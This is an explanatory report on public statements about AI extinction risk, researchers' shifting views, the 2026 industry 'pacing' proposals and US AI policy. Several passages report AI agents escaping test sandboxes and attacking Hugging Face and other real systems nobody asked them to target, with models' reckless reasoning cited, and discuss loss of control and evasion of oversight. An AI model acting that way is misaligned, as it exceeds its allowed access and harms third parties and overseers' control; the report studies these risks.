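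Signers have described the statement differently. Stuart Russell said that it only demanded adequate safety measures and was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Whether it amounts to a ban depends on how hard its conditions are to meet, and the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether they have been met. Researchers disagree so much about AI risk that a broad consensus on safety could take a very long time.

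### Which leaders signed

| | Pause, March 2023 | Extinction risk, May 2023 | Prohibition, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No | Yes | No |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No | Yes | No |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | No | Yes | No |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection AI, later Microsoft AI | No | Yes | No |
| Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI in 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | No | Yes | Yes |
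| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | No | No | No |

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the May 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but none of them signed the 2023 pause letter or the 2025 superintelligence statement. Many of their senior colleagues and Microsoft's chief technology officer also signed the May 2023 statement, but nobody from Meta's leadership did. The pause letter had much less support inside these companies. The early names in Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) include three DeepMind researchers. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), six current staff members from Anthropic, five from Google DeepMind and four from OpenAI signed the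 2025 statement, none of them leaders. Elon Musk, founder of xAI, had signed the pause letter but was missing from the 2025 statement, as Futurism's *Steves Unite* noted.

Some company heads supported stopping. Mostaque signed all three texts, and Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, signed the 2025 statement. But Mostaque's company, Stability AI, was known for image generators and had no model comparable to GPT-4, so a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have had little effect on it.

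Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that if industry leaders thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres. The three suspected that most signers thought the danger was some way off. Someone who believed that, or who expected rivals to carry on, could consistently sign the sentence and refuse a pause. It is impossible to tell from the signatures alone whether signers had these reasons or wanted to protect a commercial lead. A person could also refuse to sign these two texts and still support a slowdown in some circumstances. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei was among more than 1,200 AI company employees who in July 2026 asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if necessary.

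Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who chaired the sceptical 2009 panel, also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as nuclear war. This looks like a change of view, although the 2009 report summarised a group's discussion, and someone can think a risk is unlikely but still consider it a priority.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

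Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI, had worked part-time at Google for a decade. On 1 May 2023 he confirmed that he had left so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He said he did not want to criticise Google, according to a CNN report carried by WHDH. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* says he left mainly because AI models were improving faster than he had expected. Part of him regretted his life's work, and he consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done it. Prakash (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* that Hinton also worried it would be hard to stop "bad actors" from misusing AI.

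In a lecture in Cambridge that May, Hinton explained why he thought human-level AI would soon become superhuman. People share knowledge mostly by talking, at about 39 bits per second, while computers can transfer it between copies of a model many orders of magnitude faster. A thousand copies could therefore study different subjects and each end up with what all of them had learned. This argument is about capability, and showing that such a system would harm anyone takes the separate argument about badly specified objectives.

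Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, described his change of view in more detail in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He recalls reading a draft of Russell's 2019 book on AI risk and understanding its arguments "intellectually", but he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and carried on with his research. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language, and GPT-4 then seemed to reason better, probably without any fundamental change in design. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

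He signed the pause letter that spring. He had realised how cheaply someone could retrain a harmless model for malicious purposes or turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet. Reading more about AI safety convinced him that nobody knew how to control such an agent.

Bengio already accepted in 2019 that superhuman AI could be dangerous, so the main change was in how soon he expected it. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys also gave earlier dates, but their median estimate of harm stayed at 5%. Bengio's case, which relies on his own account of his motives, shows how a shorter timeline can change what someone thinks should be done, but not how often this happens. He warned that psychological biases could still affect people on both sides, including himself.

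Yoshua Bengio has since made AI safety his main work. He chaired an international scientific report on the subject, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported that Canada and Germany had given LawZero CAN$300 million. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (October 2026), he described his years of playing down the danger as "motivated reasoning" and asked staff who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies.

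### Yann LeCun's case against alarm

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, signed the 2015 letter on safety research but none of the three later texts. In October 2026 he still had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

LeCun's confidence rests partly on a low opinion of current AI. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds "world models", which are meant to understand their physical surroundings and predict what will happen next. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) covers a press event in Seoul where LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed slowing development. He said that today's systems were not clever enough to control humanity and that,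 outside mathematics and software, they reproduced knowledge people already had.

In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio objects to arguing as though AI will stay at its present level. He also thinks an AI could become dangerous without matching every human ability. If it equalled the best people at AI research, its developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies and might reach superintelligence within months. AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so LeCun's exception covers many of the abilities this argument depends on. If language models are a dead end, the question of control still applies to whatever replaces them, perhaps including LeCun's own systems.

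LeCun also argues that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over. He said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. The argument from gradual progress is the best part of his case, because gradual progress gives engineers time to find and fix faults, but it assumes that the early failures will be survivable. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist who signed the pause letter, doubted this. In an interview for *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), he said that developers normally release software, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with AI there may be a future "where you only have one shot".

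The two sides also disagree about what happened in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed leaks in the sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test software. Bengio called the incidents a loss of control. A leak explains how the agents got out, and engineers can fix it, but it doesn't explain why they attacked the systems they found.

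### The critics who put present harms first

The pause letter's first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Four of its authors soon replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people trust the software too much and draws attention away from the companies responsible for it. They wanted laws that require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and that hold companies accountable for what their systems produce.

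They also said the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, including worker exploitation, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. That criticism is partly unfair, because the letter raised propaganda and jobs and asked for liability rules, but it did ignore worker exploitation and data theft. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna later argued in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, and that the threat of extinction was imagined.

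Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, took a milder position. Techdirt quoted him calling the long-term concerns "valid" but saying that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. In their reply to the May 2023 statement, Lazar and colleagues accepted that AI progress might have made extinction more likely, but gave three reasons for not making its prevention a global priority. First, a malicious or reckless person using AI could probably do anything a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. Second, other harms were already happening, and society could reduce them without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. Third, the company leaders warning about rogue AI had proposed regulations that would strengthen their own power.

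Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, anticipated this kind of criticism in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. He said governments had to confront future threats while dealing with immediate ones such as misinformation, and pointed out that few people had worried about pandemics before COVID-19. Bengio argued in 2024 that nobody asks campaigners to stop discussing climate change so that child labour gets more attention. He added that laws and treaties take years to agree, so a danger some way off may still need work now. He thought people worried about current harms and people worried about future ones should unite behind regulation, because their quarrel helped companies that opposed it.

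There is little sign that talk of extinction has crowded out other concerns among researchers. In both the AI Impacts and UCL surveys, more of them worried about misinformation than about extinction. Legislators have less time, however, and may have to choose between subjects. The worry about company power is also harder to dismiss, because rules that only large companies can afford to follow would protect them from competitors. The May 2023 statement proposed no rules, so this objection applies to what its signers did elsewhere.

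Lazar and colleagues also asked whether there was a "democratic majority for creating such systems at all". The 2025 statement made similar public support a condition for developing superintelligence. In a poll the Future of Life Institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

The argument about distraction continued in 2026. That September, after a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee said on television that humanity might not exist in five years, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter, rejected that scenario in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He thinks many other risks are real, but said a constant focus on "end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse.

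### What a signature count can show

Marcus's case shows that people could sign the pause letter without believing that extinction was imminent. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then at MIT, asked early signers why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had expected a six-month pause, and a large majority did not envision the letter's apocalyptic scenarios. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Some signers hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others wanted to attract the attention of regulators or the public. The people who replied may not be typical even of early signers, but their answers show that people with very different beliefs signed the letter.

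A petition also lists only the people who agree with it, so it can't measure how opinion divides. If 300 AI professors sign, they could be most of the people the organisers asked or a tiny share of the field. The 2023 AI Impacts survey included both faster and slower progress as answers, and about as many researchers preferred faster as slower.

The signature totals are uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 signatures on the pause letter within two months, but the institute's page shows 31,810. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that pranksters added the names of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, early on, and that the institute then began checking new names. The 2025 statement grew from about 700 names at its launch to more than 134,000, over four times the 31,810 shown for the pause letter. Its signers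 include celebrities, religious leaders and members of the public, so the comparison doesn't show a fourfold rise in the number of experts who wanted to stop.

Signatures are better evidence of what named individuals think, especially when the same person has seen several texts. A few eminent signers are also enough to disprove the claim that no serious researcher is worried. A missing name is harder to interpret. Hinton, for example, didn't sign the pause letter while he was at Google, but weeks later he was one of the best-known people warning about AI.

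### After the pause letter

No major laboratory paused, and companies went on to train systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter's release. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed it, thought developers might have slowed down a little but said it was impossible to know.

Politicians responded sooner. Canada's innovation minister replied to the letter on Twitter, as The Conversation noted. By the end of May, according to Lazar and colleagues, the British prime minister's office and a White House strategy document had both mentioned the risk of extinction. In November, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

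ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Hinton's resignation had made AI front-page news within a few months, so the official attention to AI can't be credited to the letter alone. Several signers had wanted that attention, though. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, told Struckman and Kupiec that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference, but "Regulators will".

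## AI company staff and leaders who asked for a slower pace in 2026

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but not the letter asking them to pause. In 2026 all three supported a call to slow down their industry. The call followed an incident that July, when OpenAI agents left the environment of a cybersecurity test and entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

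### The July letter

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. In their view, society might need time to respond, but competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow all of them together. The signers asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools.

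The letter does not call for anyone to pause or slow down now, as Stan (2026) noted in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. It also doesn't mention extinction or specify what would justify a slowdown. Someone could sign it while believing that the world will probably never need to use tools for pacing AI.

Stan counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the *Pacing the Frontier* page later listed 1,171. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nobody in Meta's leadership had signed even the 2023 statement on extinction. But Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had joined from OpenAI in 2025, so that signature may reflect new staff more than a shift in existing leaders' views.

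The signers' comments differ in tone. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted the world to coordinate on slowing it. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote more cautiously of a "possible need" for coordination and wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, so their staff took little risk in signing it.

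### Coxon's resignation and the replies

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

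Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not dismiss it as fake. In his account, researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon accused Anthropic of racing to be first because it believed it was the only responsible developer.

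Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within two hours. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers current risks low, so his estimate is about systems that don't exist yet.

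Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected other replies. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI had not settled on a probability of literal extinction, but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace. Colleagues who disagreed with Coxon had less reason to reply, so the replies can't show how common his view is.

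Two researchers outside the companies also responded. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction was a reasonable estimate. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

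Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, collected video testimonies from AI researchers with similar fears. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Like a petition, the testimonies leave out people who aren't worried, but they give the speakers' reasons as well as their names.

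### Amodei's September essay

According to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. Since about that summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

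He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

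Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the essay within hours, while Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, dissented, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Parekh adds that Washington then called the essay a hoax. Supporting an essay commits a company to very little, and the second step depended on governments as well as companies.

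### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines possible legislation and lists steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. The legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh's summary of it can be compared with Anthropic's steps.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done |
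|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use | Published risk reports, with some passages removed |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block releases and training | Paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | Began working with embedded evaluators |
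| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps improve future ones | A wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | Capability thresholds that a model can't pass without matching gains in safety | Delayed the start of training its next model from November to January at least |

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were moving. Amodei called the voluntary steps experiments and did not commit to them permanently. He still considered a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe building AI safely was impossible.

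The waiting period was the most specific measure any of these company leaders had proposed against recursive self-improvement. Amodei described a spectrum from AI that writes code for filtering data, which companies have used for years, to AI that builds its own successor without people understanding or intervening. He thought the latter was dangerous and might be close. A waiting period would put time between generations of AI without requiring anyone to decide which kinds of AI assistance count as self-improvement.

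In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) estimated how much time the 14-day version would add. He assumed that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down would give "even an extra year or two", and only the longer waits come close to that.

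Häggström also assumed, generously, that no progress happens during the wait. In practice, Anthropic's staff can keep working on capabilities with the previous model. If the new model would make their research 25% faster, 14 days of work with the old one accomplish as much as 11.2 days with the new one, and the wait costs them

14 − 14 ÷ 1.25 = 2.8 days.

If the new model would make research ten times faster, the wait delays the company by 12.6 days. The rule slows a company very little while each model is only somewhat more useful than the last, and slows it most if self-improvement accelerates sharply. Staff could also use the two weeks to do safety and security research with the new model and to look for faults in it before it helps train a successor.

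### Old beliefs and new ones

Earlier statements by several of the insiders who spoke out in September suggest that they had long believed the risk was large and had more recently come to think it was near, although the September statements gave the impression that insiders had suddenly become much more afraid.

Hinton's figure had not risen. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. In April 2023 Christiano published estimates of 22% for an AI takeover and 46% for humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Those estimates were not tied to a calendar date, so the rough date implied by his phrase "in the very near term" seems new.

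In September 2025, Amodei had already put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. In January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), he criticised AI "doomerism" in a long essay but wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Semafor reported that he then wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies while taking care to avoid catastrophe. In June, he opened *Policy on the AI Exponential* by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He was worried then that governments were moving too slowly to keep up with AI, and by September he also thought that AI was moving too fast for the people building it.

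His view of slowing down had changed. In 2023, he wrote, a pause "made little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks extra time is more valuable because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Supporters of the 2023 pause might answer that it was also meant to give governments and developers time to write safety rules, which didn't require a misbehaving model. Still, like Yoshua Bengio in 2023, he changed his view of what should be done.

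Coxon and Hubinger presented their fears as beliefs their colleagues already held, and Hubinger's "we really do earnestly believe" reads more as a disclosure than a change of mind. He didn't say in the post whether his own estimate had gone up. He gave a more than 10% chance that everyone would die within ten years, which is a worse outcome over a shorter period than the one in a 2023 survey by Katja Grace's team. In that survey, 41% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years.

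Over a few weeks, new evidence and a second look led Anthropic to a less flattering account of its own incidents. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during three tests, and attributed this more to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, after finding a fourth case, it focused on alignment. It concluded that faulty test setups had made the break-ins possible but that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to go ahead, as Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

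### How freely staff can speak

Coxon claimed that employees were hiding their fears, and the replies from his former colleagues support him to some extent. If he is right, public statements understate how worried employees are, and a wave of warnings may only mean that speaking has become easier. Many of those who replied still worked at the companies, and Amodei sided with Coxon on most points, so staff at Anthropic had some reason to think they could speak.

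On 5 October, Coxon and other former insiders testified before the New York City Council. Their warnings included the view that humanity is "more likely than not" to lose control of AI. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk was. Hubinger had given a numerical estimate on his personal account four weeks earlier.

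Four days after the hearing, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press covered both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of his job.

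Both accounts could be partly true, since talking to an outside evaluator can be safety work and also break a confidentiality rule. The effect on other employees is the same whichever account is right. The three feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If it did, silence from OpenAI staff after October is weak evidence that they aren't worried.

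### Marketing and regulatory capture

Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about threats to humanity to make their products sound all-powerful. In September they could point to the timing, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion.

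Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and said he was leaving the industry. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn" his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether Thomas and his colleagues would do so once the share sale made them rich. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity than Thomas's promise, because Thomas risked nothing by making an offer that nobody can take up.

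Marketing also explains some statements better than others. A company might gain from seeming to have extremely powerful models, but it is hard to see how it gains when its head of alignment science says it has no plan for controlling them. Hinton and Christiano had given similar estimates years before Anthropic sold any shares. But Anthropic's public caution doesn't seem to have hurt it with investors. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), though they could have risen for other reasons.

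David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December. The term means companies getting rules that serve their own interests, often by making it harder for competitors to catch up.

Several parts of the plan don't fit that description well. Small developers would be exempt. Companies seeking favourable rules usually want protection from lawsuits and a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not shield a company from liability for harm.

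Sacks's suspicion is more plausible when applied to pacing itself. Limits on how fast companies can develop frontier models would tend to keep today's leaders ahead, because a rival that caught up would face the same limits before it could overtake them. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without "sacrificing commercial advantage". In most industries, an agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly would look like a cartel, which may be why he expects legal obstacles. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei's answer in November was to let a government, or testers it licenses, block models. That would take the final decision away from the companies, but it leaves open who would write the standards.

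### Whether one company could slow down alone

The companies kept releasing models while their leaders talked about slowing down. Meta introduced Muse Wonder in October, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. These releases were consistent with the September essay, which had ruled out a halt. Anthropic later paused its general releases, but such a pause mostly protects the public from misuse. A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one, so slowing recursive self-improvement depends on the internal measures.

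Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, accused the companies of overstating the coordination problem and argued that each could slow down alone. Häggström agreed, writing that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. He objected that Amodei wanted waits of 60 to 90 days but wouldn't adopt them without guarantees that OpenAI and others would do the same.

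The usual reply is that a company that stops leaves the lead to whoever is least worried about the danger, which in many versions of the argument includes developers in China. *Against SURA*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues against the proposal to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, wrote replies defending it. Amodei has a further reason to stay near the front, which is his belief in a "race to the top", where a successful company's safety practices spread because rivals want to recruit the same people. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz accepts that good practices can spread this way but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and if they are, spreading them does not justify the extra speed.

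Anthropic's conduct gives Irving's argument some support. The company started three measures without waiting for anyone, and the delay of at least six weeks is substantial because, by Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can evidently slow down by weeks and stay competitive, but that doesn't show it could slow down by a year. If its rivals carried on, the main effect might be to change which company reached dangerous capabilities first. Irving's argument is strongest against companies that use the need for coordination as a reason to do nothing in the meantime.

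### Misuse and ordinary security

Like Seth Lazar and colleagues in 2023, other sceptics think people using AI are a greater danger than AI acting on its own. After Coxon's resignation, Hall found a related view among security specialists. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, said the break-ins so far had "generally been security incidents". He accepted that alignment looks much harder than his own work, so he thought better security might be the more achievable place to start.

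The incidents fit neither description completely. Better barriers would have kept the agents inside their test environments, as Dinaburg's view implies. But nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was not a case of human misuse. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne also doubted that existing defences, which specialists developed to stop people, would hold against thousands of agents working together. She said that "at a certain point" a motivated and smart collective "will figure out a way".

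The two dangers call for partly different measures. Filters on a released model make it harder for customers to misuse, but a 14-day wait before internal use does not. Protecting a company's computers from intruders helps with both dangers, because thieves could misuse a stolen model and an escaping model has to get past the same defences. Anthropic used part of its delay for this work, and Amodei reported that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

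## The United States government from 2023 to 2026

The United States had no law letting the government block dangerous AI models when Dario Amodei asked for one in November 2026. Since 2023, presidents have set most federal AI policy through executive orders. An order tells federal agencies what to do, but it can bind companies only under a power that Congress has already granted, and the next president can cancel it.

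Very little of what the executive branch did in these years changed companies' legal obligations. Much of it affected only what officials said about AI or what companies agreed to do.

| Date | Step | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Companies' commitments to the White House | Voluntary practice |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Law: developers of the largest models had to report to the government |
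| January 2025 | Repeal of that order; Executive Order 14179 | Law: the duty to report ended |
| June 2025 | New name for the AI Safety Institute | Mostly words |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Words, and priorities for agencies |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Instructions to agencies; the state laws stayed in force |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary practice |
| June 2026 | Commerce Department action on two Anthropic models | Binding on one company |
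| 10 and 14 September 2026 | Trump's denials of extinction risk | Words |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary practice |
| October 2026 | AI task force | Government organisation, with no new rules |
| November 2026 | Trump's remarks on guardrails and regulation | Words |
| 3 December 2026 | Deadlines under the accord | Voluntary practice |

### From promises to a duty to report

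In 2016 the White House concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little impact on policy. President Joe Biden's administration took a greater interest after ChatGPT and the public warnings of spring 2023. That July it announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The companies promised to "red-team" their models, which means having people attack a system to find its flaws. According to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), the tests were to cover misuse, risks to society and national security dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The full text of the commitments also mentions a model's capacity to copy itself, which is a step in many accounts of loss of control. A company that found something alarming was still free to release the model. Paul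 Scharre of the think tank CNAS called the commitments "a valuable first step" but said they had to lead to binding regulation, in the think tank's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Fifteen companies had signed by the end of 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

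On 30 October 2023 Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which made part of this a legal duty. Its strictest rules applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave the examples of a model that could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The last example is close to loss of control. The order does not mention extinction, and safety and security is one of its eight principles, alongside others such as workers' rights, privacy and civil rights.

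Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department when they were training such a model or planning to, how they protected it from theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Until the government wrote its own guidance on testing, they also had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and "self-replication or propagation".

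As a temporary threshold, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about a fifth of that, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. Owners of large computing clusters had to report them too, if a cluster could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the threshold for models in

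10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

A real training run would take longer, because no cluster runs at its maximum. Under the two thresholds, officials would have learned who was training a very large model and who had the means to start training one.

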